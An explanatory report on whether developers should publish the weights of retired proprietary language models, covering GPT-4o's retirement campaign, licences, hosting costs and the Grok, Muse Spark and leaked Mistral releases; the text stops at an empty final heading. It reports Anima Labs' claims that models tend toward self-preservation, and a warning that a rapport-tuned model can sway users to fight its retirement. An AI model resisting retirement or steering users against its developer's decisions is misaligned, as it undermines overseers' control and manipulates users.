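# Releasing the weights of retired proprietary language models: the third-party market and the risks

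## What is a retired model, and what would publishing its weights hand over?

A retired language model is an AI model that its developer has stopped offering to the public. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually retire a major model 12 to 30 months after launch. The company keeps the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, but almost never publishes them. Some users, researchers and campaigners want companies to publish these weights so that other people can run the old models. Independent hosts might be able to build a business on a published model, or it might interest only a few enthusiasts. The developer could not take the weights back once they were published.

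### How a proprietary model reaches its users

A language model continues text. Its architecture is a fixed plan of calculations, and its weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, used in those calculations. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as values set during training, which the architecture needs in order to turn an input into an output. The same architecture would produce gibberish if random numbers replaced the weights.

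Inference means running the finished model. Software first splits the user's text into tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one, and the calculation runs again with that token added. An answer of 750 words takes about a thousand rounds. The weights have to stay in the memory of fast processors while the model is on offer, so keeping it available costs money even when few people use it.

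With a proprietary model, all this happens on machines owned by the developer or by a cloud company under contract. Most people use the model through an app such as ChatGPT. Programmers use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the developer's servers and receive the output, usually for a fee per token. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, lists a price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model. At that rate the 750-word answer costs about two cents, plus the cost of the question and of any reasoning the model writes out first. Customers can send requests until the developer retires the model, but they never receive the weights.

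### The stages of retirement

Retirement starts with a notice called a deprecation. A deprecated model still works, but it has a shutdown date and usually a recommended replacement. The developer then removes the model from its chat app, shuts down the API versions, and stores the weights. These steps can be many months apart. For GPT-4o, which users campaigned to keep, about seventeen months separate the first removal from the last scheduled shutdown of a general text version.

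OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. It removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, then restored it after paying subscribers asked for more time and said they preferred its warmth. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o again on 13 February and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Organisations on business and education plans could keep using it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots they build on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Old conversations stayed in users' accounts, but newer models now continue them.

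OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o from its API on a separate schedule. *Deprecations*, the company's log of shutdowns, lists 17 February 2026 as the end date for "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API's name for the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, and 23 October 2026 for the original May 2024 version. The August and November 2024 versions are currently scheduled to run until 14 January 2027. So in early December 2026, GPT-4o is gone from the chat app, but programmers can still pay to use it.

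"GPT-4o" is the name of several sets of weights, so anyone who asks for a release has to say which one. A former ChatGPT user who misses how the model talked probably wants the chat version, while a researcher repeating an experiment wants the exact dated version it used. There are also related models for speech and transcription. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's voice mode uses a similar base model to GPT-4o but is a different model.

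Shutting down a model ends access to it but does not necessarily delete its weights. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o in 2025 because it still had the weights, and it now tells developers that some of them may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights long term. A developer can therefore reverse a retirement as long as it keeps the weights and is willing to provide the hardware to run them.

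### How fast models retire

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, and at least three months for specialised variants. But its schedule shows only three months for the last general versions of GPT-4o. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice. Customers of Claude Opus 3 got about six months in 2025, while customers of Claude Opus 4.1 got 61 days in 2026. Anthropic also commits to keeping its newest models available for at least a year from launch.

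Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a shutdown as the point where a model is completely off. Google Cloud, which sells the same models to businesses, retired each version of Gemini 1.5 Pro exactly a year after its release. But lately Google has often rerouted requests to another model instead. Since 1 December 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have returned output from Gemini 3.8 Flash, at Flash's price. On 18 September Google still described the 2.5 models as not deprecated, and it gave notice on 2 November.

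| Developer | Model | Version or launch date | End of access | Time in service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 months | 6 months |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
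| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 months | 3 months |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 (rerouted) | 17 months | 1 month |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 (rerouted) | 2 months | 2 weeks |

Gemini 4 Argon is an extreme case, but not the only one. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and was sending its traffic to a successor by 8 October. Few people will have built much on a model that lasted eight weeks, so calls for release are more likely to concern models that were in service long enough for people to depend on them.

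The companies' stated reason for retiring models is mostly capacity. Anthropic says it retires old models to make room for new ones, and its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* also cites maintenance overhead. Google gave a similar reason when it restricted the 2.5 models to existing users. This matters for a third-party market because a developer can drop a model that still earns more than it costs to run if the same processors would earn more with a newer one. An independent host has no new proprietary model competing for its machines, but it could run many open-weight models instead.

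### What a release contains and what it leaves out

A usable release has five parts. The weights come as large files. A model with 70 billion weights, at the common precision of two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. The tokenizer converts text into the tokens the model was trained on, and back. For a chat model, it usually comes with a template for marking where each speaker's turn begins. The architecture description gives the number of layers, their width and how they connect, so that software can put each weight in the right place. Inference code performs the calculation. Hosts often use free general-purpose programs for this, but somebody has to adapt them if the architecture is unusual, as a proprietary model's may well be. The last part is a licence, which sets out what recipients may do with the other four.

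Most releases omit the training data and the training code. A host can still serve the model and fine-tune it, since fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and a small set of new examples. The omission limits researchers more, because without the data they cannot check whether it included a test's questions or trace a model's odd behavior to the texts that caused it.

The weights also leave out the systems that the developer runs around the model. Some safeguards are in the weights, because training has made the model likely to refuse certain requests, and a copy will refuse them too until somebody trains that out. Other safeguards are separate systems. OpenAI's filter for harmful text, for example, is a separate model, and OpenAI replaced an older version of it in October 2025 on a different timetable from its chat models. The company also estimates users' ages to treat under-18s differently,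 and a developer can watch traffic for signs of abuse and close accounts. A host would have to build its own versions of these systems or go without, and a person running the model at home would almost certainly go without.

The same gap affects people who want their old chatbot back. ChatGPT gives its models hidden instructions, saved memories about the user, and tools such as web search. If another company ran the GPT-4o weights without these, the model could seem like a somewhat different character.

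### Open weights, open source and licences

Most downloadable models are open-weight, meaning that their weights are public but the means of making them are not. People often call any downloadable model open source, but the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reserves that term for systems that come with all the necessary code, data and parameters under legal terms the Initiative approves. That includes the software used in training and all the training data that the developer can legally share. Many well-known releases fall short of this standard, including Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite, according to slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for open-source offices in companies and public bodies. The slides give Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models, as examples that meet it.

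Mistral published Mixtral under Apache 2.0, one of the most permissive software licences, but a permissive licence does not make a model open source if the training materials are missing. An open-weight release is the realistic prospect for a retired proprietary model, because a full open-source release would mean publishing training code that the developer may still use and data that it may have no right to share.

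A host cares much more about the licence than the training data. Under a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, anyone may run the model, alter it and charge for access, on light conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. A non-commercial licence allows research and private use but forbids selling access, so a host would need a separate agreement with the developer. Some custom licences fall in between. Meta's Llama licences, for example, permit most commercial use but require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta first. A developer that published a retired model on non-commercial terms would satisfy some researchers and hobbyists but rule out a lawful market.

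### Why publication cannot be reversed

A developer that finds a serious fault in a model on its own servers can retrain it, add a filter, block a customer or switch the model off, and the change reaches every user at once. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this to other people's copies, and anyone who has downloaded the files can run them offline, pass them on and ignore any correction. The developer can delete its own download page and ask large websites to remove theirs, but it has no list of who holds a copy. Changing the licence later would do little, since common permissive licences do not let the publisher revoke rights from people who keep to the terms, and people who mean harm will ignore the licence. Weights can spread even when a developer restricts access to them. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about two weeks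 a copy was circulating on file-sharing networks. Publication is therefore irreversible, while a company that keeps a retired model private can still publish it later.

### What would count as a viable market

A retired model has a viable market if at least one third-party host covers its costs on that model for a year or more without subsidy. A third-party host is a company or group, other than the developer, that runs the model and sells or gives access to it. Its costs include processors, electricity, staff and any safeguards it runs. Subsidies include grants, donated computing, payments from the developer and profits from the host's other models. The minimum is a year because the first weeks after a release attract curious visitors, and a host can learn little from them about steady demand.

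Two weaker outcomes could be mistaken for success. In the first, hobbyists download the model and run it at home or on rented machines. They may value it highly, and this would be enough for some of the people who ask for a release. But it excludes anyone who lacks the equipment or the skill, and a business would learn nothing from it about whether customers would pay.

In the second, a commercial host adds the model to its catalogue and later drops it. This happens even to popular open-weight models. In July 2026 Google Cloud gave three months' notice that it would stop hosting 16 of them, including DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 and the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. It gave no reasons, so the models may not have been losing money. The weights remained public, so customers could still deploy the models themselves, but they would have to arrange the machines and pay for them even when no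 requests came in.

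## Why do users and researchers ask for release?

Most requests for a retired model's weights concern GPT-4o. The campaign over it started as an attempt to keep OpenAI offering the model. The request for weights gained support mainly once OpenAI was about to withdraw it, and far fewer people have signed that request than the one to keep the model available.

### The campaign over GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest run since the original ChatGPT model, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). A petition to keep it available began collecting signatures in April 2025, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

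OpenAI removed GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Users filled a Reddit question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with complaints that the new model was worse. Altman soon agreed to let paying subscribers keep choosing GPT-4o, and said the company would watch usage before deciding how long to offer it. The model was back within days. QbitAI calls this the campaign's only success.

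On 23 August 2025, Jacqui Damore started *Open Source GPT-4o*, which seems to be the earliest petition for the weights. Damore has since rewritten the text around the February 2026 retirement, so the original request may have been different.

In September 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes used another model when they had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional. By the campaign's account, Altman said in October that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o". On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model in 15 days.

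A second petition for the weights, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), appeared on 1 February. On 10 February the #keep4o movement issued a press release, *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), demanding restored access, an apology, and the text-only weights of GPT-4o and the related model GPT-4.1. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February as planned. According to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, some users in China, who reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks because the authorities block it, reportedly wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank. On 28 February about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

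The most specific request came in late July 2026 from opensource4o, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation. According to QbitAI's report on its public statement, the coalition wants OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under Apache 2.0, and argues that this is safe because OpenAI had rated the model low-risk in several categories. If OpenAI is not ready to decide, the coalition asks it to promise publicly not to delete the weights.

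In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to offer programmers a fixed, dated version of the improved model then running in ChatGPT. Wu found that it never did, and that the last fixed version dates from November 2024. Programmers could reach the later chat versions only through "chatgpt-4o-latest", which no longer works. Critics of the retirement say the versions still on sale do not match the chat model's conversational depth.

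On 7 October 2026 a long-standing supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed "archival open weights", a general policy under which OpenAI would publish the weights of models it no longer develops. OpenAI would keep the training data, training methods and internal tools. BlueBeba compared this to handing over a cooked dish without the recipe. OpenAI would have no duty to run the published models for anyone.

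| Petition | Created | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT* | April 2025 | Keep the model in ChatGPT and the API | Over 21,000 (16 Feb 2026); 23,930 (11 Oct 2026) |
| *Open Source GPT-4o* | 23 Aug 2025 | Weights under an open licence | About 1,000 (around Feb 2026); 1,966 (12 May 2026) |
| *Save GPT-4o* | 1 Feb 2026 | Weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence | 463 (22 May 2026); 472 (11 Oct 2026) |
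| *Preserve Legacy GPT Models* | By May 2026 | Weights of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 | 255 (16 May 2026) |

The three petitions for weights had fewer than 2,700 supporters in total in May, even if nobody signed more than one. That is about a ninth of the number who have asked OpenAI to keep the service. *Save GPT-4o* gained nine signatures between May and October. The February count for the service petition comes from La Opinión's *Adiós a ChatGPT 4o* (2026), and the last petition in the table is Foster's *OpenAI: Preserve Legacy GPT Models*.

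The comparison is rough, because the service petition started earlier and got more press, and many of its signers would presumably welcome a release too. But most of them asked for a model they could open in ChatGPT, and they couldn't use a set of files until somebody built a service on it. A host could sell access to the model under the coalition's licence terms, but not under those of *Save GPT-4o*.

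### What the users' posts show

The best-known study of the protest is *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University (2026). Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025, covering the model's first removal and its return. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, often as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it, for example in their work, with 6% counted in both groups. Nearly 60% fitted none of the ten themes.

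These figures are shares of posts from only 381 accounts, whose owners had chosen to protest in public. The posts give some people's reasons for objecting, and companionship came up about twice as often as practical reliance. Because the sample is small and self-selected, it can't be used to estimate how common either was among GPT-4o's users.

Lai also found that posts describing the change as forced on users were more likely to talk about rights, consent and choice. According to the campaign's press release, 51.6% of posts that described coercion used this language, compared with 14.9% of posts that did not. The press release describes the protest as a "mathematically predictable" reaction, but Lai claims only an association, measured by matching words and phrases within the same posts. The press release also says Lai established that the removal caused a "neurological" bereavement, but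 Lai analysed posts and took no neurological measurements.

Wu later used a language model to sort 61,846 original posts from a much longer period, August 2025 to March 2026. Besides access, users discussed how GPT-4o had changed while it was still available, whether its replacements were adequate, and how OpenAI had handled the decisions. Publishing the weights would not address some of these complaints. For example, users angry about 15 days' notice have a good case for longer notice, which OpenAI could give without releasing the weights.

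### Continuity for people who depend on one model

People learn a model's quirks and build routines around it, and a replacement can score higher on tests but suit those routines less well. One creative professional in Lai's sample called the sudden loss of GPT-4o "a huge blow to business". OpenAI partly accepted this concern when it restored the model in 2025 to give subscribers more time to adapt.

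Campaigners make a stronger claim for disabled users. Damore describes GPT-4o as assistive technology and urges supporters to file complaints under the Americans with Disabilities Act, but cites no ruling that a chatbot model qualifies. In a survey of 604 people reported by the #keep4o movement, 47% of those who used GPT-4o for accessibility said their therapists viewed this positively, and none said GPT-5.2 met their needs. The campaign ran the survey, and people who missed the model had the most reason to answer, so the results suggest that some people valued GPT-4o a great deal but are weak evidence about users in general.

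Many users complained that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, tested this complaint and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. Users may still have lost something, because a person can miss a particular way of talking even if a clinician rates the replacement as equally empathetic. But users' attachment to a model is a questionable measure of how much it benefits them. The paper cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can influence its users to fight its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety concern.

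A release would most help users who have money or technical skill. A business that ran its own copy would not have to rebuild its work when a supplier retired the model. Someone who used GPT-4o on a phone for companionship would depend on a third-party host, which could also close or drop the model.

### Repeating research and keeping a historical record

Once a developer retires a proprietary model, nobody outside the company can rerun published experiments on it. Wu's study could become impossible to repeat exactly, because it used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, for the formal sorting of the posts. The problem is worse for studies of "chatgpt-4o-latest", because that name never referred to a fixed version.

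Researchers may also want to study retired models to answer questions that nobody has thought of yet. Vale.Rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost* gives the example of the model behind ChatGPT's launch in 2022. It changed how the public saw AI, but outsiders can no longer run new tests on it or compare its biases with those of later models. The essay adds that companies escape some scrutiny when their old models are unavailable, because critics cannot check claims about a model they cannot run.

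Research is one of the better arguments for publishing weights. A researcher with the files can keep a model fixed, study its internal workings and let others check the results, none of which requires a large market or a commercial licence. But researchers could not reproduce an experiment on the ChatGPT app from the weights alone, and some studies need only a way to send the old model questions, which a developer could offer to approved researchers.

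The historical argument is less urgent. Future historians may want to question the model that hundreds of millions of people used in 2025, rather than read about it. But they could do so just as well if OpenAI published it twenty years from now, as long as nobody deletes it before then. In *Request for Transparency Regarding GPT-4o Deprecation Process*, the developer Lify asked OpenAI only for a policy on whether it keeps or deletes retired weights, minimum documentation, and a period for outside comment before it retires a major model.

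The Vale.Rocks essay favors publishing old models but doubts that companies have any reason to do it. It also discusses a 2024 proposal by Johnson and Obradovich that a public body or third party could host retired models, but is "not convinced demand is, or will be, high enough" to pay for that.

### Independence from one supplier

Businesses and governments have their own reasons to want weights. On 24 July 2026 a group of companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta published a letter supporting open-weight models. The companies argued that customers want assurance that they will not be "locked into a single provider", and that a model they can run anywhere gives them that assurance. IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) reproduces the letter.

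The worry became more concrete that June, when the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds (*Europe and Open Source AI*, 2026). The controls lasted only weeks, but European customers had no say in when they began or ended.

Independence is a good reason to have capable open-weight models, but a much weaker reason to publish retired ones. A ministry that wants independence can already download a current open-weight model, and will usually prefer it to a proprietary model from 2024. The exception is a customer that has already built a system around the retired model and would find it expensive to switch.

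OpenAI has accepted the general argument for open weights. IT-Online listed it among the companies lobbying for more restrictions, but TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that it also signed the July letter. It had already published its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, two days before it first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* recommends such models to governments and institutions that cannot send data abroad or use an outside cloud. However, OpenAI built gpt-oss for release, and it has not released the weights of its retired ChatGPT models.

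### Too old to serve, too valuable to publish?

BlueBeba accused OpenAI of retiring GPT-4o as outdated while treating it as too valuable to ever release. The February press release had similarly argued that OpenAI should release its older models to the public if it considers them obsolete.

A company can have reasons to withhold a model it has retired, so the charge of contradiction is weaker than it sounds. It may retire the model to free processors while the files still contain something a competitor could use. The Vale.Rocks essay makes this point about old models that share some "special sauce" with their successors. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) noted that OpenAI was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property to itself when it released gpt-oss. A company might also withhold a model with no commercial value because it thinks publication would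 be dangerous. OpenAI still sells two versions of GPT-4o to programmers, so that model is not too old to serve.

The campaigners have a stronger case when they object to OpenAI withholding the weights forever. What competitors could learn from GPT-4o is likely to be worth less each year, so commercial secrecy might justify delaying release for some years, but hardly a permanent refusal. OpenAI could reply by naming a date or a condition for release.

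### Anima Labs' case against retirement

The fullest argument against retiring models is *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025; revised April 2026), from Anima Labs, a group that studies language models and their possible interests. The paper assumes that developers will keep the weights in any case, and objects to ending the commercial services through which the public can use a model privately. Most of its argument therefore concerns continued service, and some of it is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights.

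Tessera and Janus start from the fact that nobody knows whether language models have moral status. They also report signs that models tend towards self-preservation, and they doubt that training can reliably remove this tendency. If they are right, routine retirement could bring models and developers into conflict, and later models could learn of this from their training text. They think that keeping old models running costs little, so reasonable doubt is enough to justify it. These arguments support keeping a model in service with somebody who would look after it. They give little support to publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could retrain the model until nothing remained of the character that Tessera and Janus want to protect.

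Tessera and Janus argue that the relationships users and communities form around a model do not simply resume if it comes back later. This argument also favours unbroken service, because a release after retirement would come too late for many of those relationships.

Their arguments from culture and research do support publishing the weights. They compare a retired model to an author nobody can ask anything new, and they value old models as records of how the world looked at a particular date, before later ideas became common knowledge. They also argue that developers will not think of every useful research question and may avoid ones that threaten their own interests. Both arguments depend on many different people being able to run the model, and publication would ensure that better than a developer's promise of access.

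Even so, Tessera and Janus suggest remedies short of publication, either a non-profit foundation that would host old models while protecting the developer's trade secrets or access for researchers with monitoring and limits on use. They also dispute that old models are a burden. They argue that most of the cost is in maintaining software, and that a cloud company could run an old model only for customers who pay upfront for dedicated machines. They say that when Anthropic retired one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was still drawing more traffic than many newer models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. That suggests an outside host might have found customers, at least at first. Traffic figures alone cannot establish Tessera and Janus's further claim that the model was profitable.

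### OpenAI's reasons and its silence on the weights

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o in February because newer models had made it unnecessary for most people. The company said feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality, better support for creative work and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that nearly all use had moved to GPT-5.2, which campaigners dispute, and that retiring models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gave much the same reason for retiring two more models, o3 and GPT-4.5.

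Safety was not among the stated reasons, although OpenAI had earlier said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by reducing unhealthy emotional reliance, and several families had sued the company over GPT-4o. The retirement announcement did not mention the weights either. According to QbitAI, OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners' requests by 11 October 2026, more than two months after the coalition's statement. It had neither refused to publish GPT-4o nor promised to keep it.

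## What happened when developers published older models?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Meta have each published the weights of models that they had first kept private. Commercial hosts responded very differently to the two companies. Five hosts were selling access to Meta's Muse Spark Open within a day of its release. But Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model files, listed no company that offered xAI's Grok 2.5. Neither model had a following like GPT-4o's, so these cases are a better guide to what hosts look for than to what devoted users would pay.

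### Grok-1

xAI published Grok-1, the model behind its first chatbot, on 17 March 2024, roughly four months after launch according to Futurism. The licence was Apache 2.0, so anyone could run the model and charge for access.

But xAI released only a raw base model, saved when pre-training ended in October 2023, according to its *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024). In pre-training, a model learns to continue text from a very large collection. Developers then train it further to answer questions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. xAI did not release the version that had this further training, so nobody could use the files to bring back the Grok they had talked to. A host that wanted to offer a chatbot would have had to train the base model further itself.

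A host would also have needed expensive machines. Grok-1 has 314 billion weights, and the download was 318 gigabytes. Willison estimated in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (2024) that the model probably needed about 320 gigabytes of processor memory. Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each token passes through only some of the weights, in this case about a quarter. This reduces the calculation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need a different quarter.

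The AI search company Perplexity planned to fine-tune Grok-1 for conversational search, according to Sumability's *xAI Open-Sources Code for 314-Billion Parameter Grok AI Model*, a summary of press coverage. It is unclear whether Perplexity offered the result, or whether any other host sold access to the model. A month after Grok-1's release, Meta published Llama 3, whose 70-billion-weight version did better than Grok-1 on standard tests with less than a quarter of the weights.

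### Grok 2.5

Tweakers' *xAI brengt AI-model Grok 3 uit voor betalende abonnees* reported that when xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it said it would publish Grok 2 once the new model was stable, which it expected within a few months. xAI released the weights in August. Musk called the model Grok 2.5 and said it had been xAI's best the year before, while the download page lists it as Grok 2.

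This time xAI published the finished chat model. It left out the base model, the training data and the training code, according to the European Open Source AI Index. People who want a familiar chatbot back don't need the missing parts.

xAI's download page, *Grok 2*, lists a size of about 500 gigabytes and a requirement for eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* reports 268 billion weights, which is consistent with that size at two bytes per weight. xAI's recommended set-up compresses each weight to one byte, so each processor holds about 34 gigabytes of the model and has some memory left for the calculation. Very few people own such a machine, and a host would have to pay for one around the clock.

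Press accounts disagreed about whether a host could sell access to Grok 2. Beebom called the licence non-commercial, while The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported that businesses could use the model if they followed xAI's guidelines. The version of the licence dated 4 November (xAI, 2025) supports The Decoder's account, because it permits commercial use by companies that follow xAI's acceptable use policy. xAI may have changed the wording after August, which could explain the disagreement.

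Even so, the licence gives a host several reasons to hesitate. It describes the permission as revocable, so a host could rent machines and find customers, then lose the right to serve them. The permission also depends on a policy that xAI publishes on its website and could rewrite. In most cases, the licence ends if the host joins a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a copyright or patent. One clause forbids anyone to train other general-purpose models on Grok's output, but a different clause says that the agreement doesn't restrict the use of outputs. A business customer might want a lawyer's opinion on these two clauses before building on the model.

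Hugging Face counted 7,813 downloads of Grok 2.5 in one month. People had published seven fine-tuned versions and ten compressed ones. None of the inference providers listed on the site offered the model, though 92 users had asked for one to do so. The list covers only hosts that work with Hugging Face, so another company may have sold access. A listed host may also have offered the model and later dropped it. But the list includes several of the largest hosts of open-weight models, and the fact that none of them offered Grok 2.5 suggests that they did not expect it to be profitable.

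The downloads show continuing curiosity, but not how many people ran the model, since anyone can download the files without having the eight processors needed to run it. Spheron's *Deploy Grok 2.5 on GPU Cloud* (2026) describes the model as still one of the more downloaded of about 270 billion weights. However, few models are that size, and Spheron rents out processors, so it had an interest in making the model sound popular.

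Hosts also had better models to choose from. In its report on the release, Beebom already described the Chinese models Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 as the leading open-weight models. Customers who wanted a capable, cheap model had little reason to ask for Grok 2.5, and few people seem to have wanted it in particular.

### The delay to Grok 3

In August 2025 Musk said that xAI would publish Grok 3 in about six months. In February 2026 he answered "Yes" when somebody on X asked about making the model openly available, according to TechBriefly (2026). The weights had still not appeared a year after his August 2025 statement, according to 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, but this is a weak source because it summarizes a Reddit discussion. It is unclear whether xAI has published the model since.

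If that account is right, the release was already about six months late by then. A host can't reserve machines or sign up customers for a model that may arrive at any time or never. Delay also makes the model less valuable, because competing open-weight models keep improving.

### Muse Spark 1.2

Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model in April 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company hoped to open-source future versions. Version 1.2 followed on 5 August (OpenRouter, *Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026), and five days later Meta promised to publish its weights within a few weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026).

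Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October, nine weeks after promising to. The model was only ten weeks old, but it was no longer Meta's newest. OpenRouter's *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) dates the next version to 2 September, and in October Meta had also introduced the more advanced Muse Wonder, which it is keeping private.

Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, explains that Meta gave Muse Spark 1.2 further safety training before publishing it as Muse Spark Open, because other people would run it without the safeguards in Meta's own services. The published model therefore differs somewhat from the one Meta had been selling, although the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) suggests that they are the same. OpenAI might well give GPT-4o similar training before releasing it. That could make the release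 safer, but it could also change the way of talking that many of the model's former users want back.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) named six hosts that were ready on the first day, along with the marketplace OpenRouter. The next morning, MapleHill Labs' *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) showed five hosts, all charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. At that price, a 750-word answer costs less than half a cent. At least two of the hosts, Baseten and Nebius, were running a compressed version that stores most weights in four bits each.

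OpenRouter had listed Muse Spark 1.2 at exactly the same price when the model had only one host. The five new hosts had probably copied that price or agreed on it with Meta, so it is weak evidence of what they spend to run the model.

Meta's licence makes the launch harder to interpret. Developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software without paying. But a company that sells hosted access needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million in 12 months, Riley reports. The larger hosts presumably signed such agreements, and the terms could include payments or other help from either side. Nebius also receives substantial investment from Meta, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The launch shows that a developer can find hosts for a model it has replaced, but it is much too early to know whether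 those hosts can cover their costs for a year without a subsidy.

Comparison with Muse Spark Open also helps explain what went wrong for Grok 2.5. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, about three times as many, so size alone cannot have kept hosts away from Grok 2.5. It is cheaper to run than its size suggests, because each token uses only 42 billion weights, about half as many as in Grok-1. It was also competitive when it came out, which gave customers a practical reason to pay for it even if they had never used Muse Spark. In Meta's comparison, it scored 89.2 on a test of finding and using the right software tools, ahead of every rival listed. On a coding test it scored 76.4, behind the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, which scored 85.

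Muse Spark Open's licence is looser than xAI's about training other models. Developers may use Muse Spark Open to train smaller models, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. That gives some businesses a reason to run it even if they would not choose it for their final product.

Both companies had reasons to publish that OpenAI may not share. Musk had repeatedly attacked OpenAI for keeping its models closed, and Futurism criticised him for keeping most of his own closed too. In August, Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to stand out from rivals that keep their best systems private. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has said that Meta also generally holds back its most advanced models, for reasons of security and performance. Publishing the previous version lets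 the company offer an open model while it sells the newest.

### The leaked Mistral model

A leak in January 2024 gives some evidence of what hobbyists want. An anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-weight model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a private model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. Mistral had made the model by training Meta's Llama 2 further. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader might credit Mistral, but he did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

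The leaked model came without a licence and only in compressed form. People used it anyway because it was better than most models they could download at the time. They converted the files back into a format suitable for fine-tuning and blended the model with others. One blend, Midnight Miqu, became a favourite for fiction and role-play.

Mistral considered this model old, yet hobbyists were enthusiastic about it, partly because of how it wrote. That is encouraging for people who want GPT-4o for its style. But the files were free and ran on much cheaper machines than the Grok models need. Nobody had Mistral's permission to sell access, so the leak doesn't show whether a lawful host would make money.

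### Why OpenAI built gpt-oss instead

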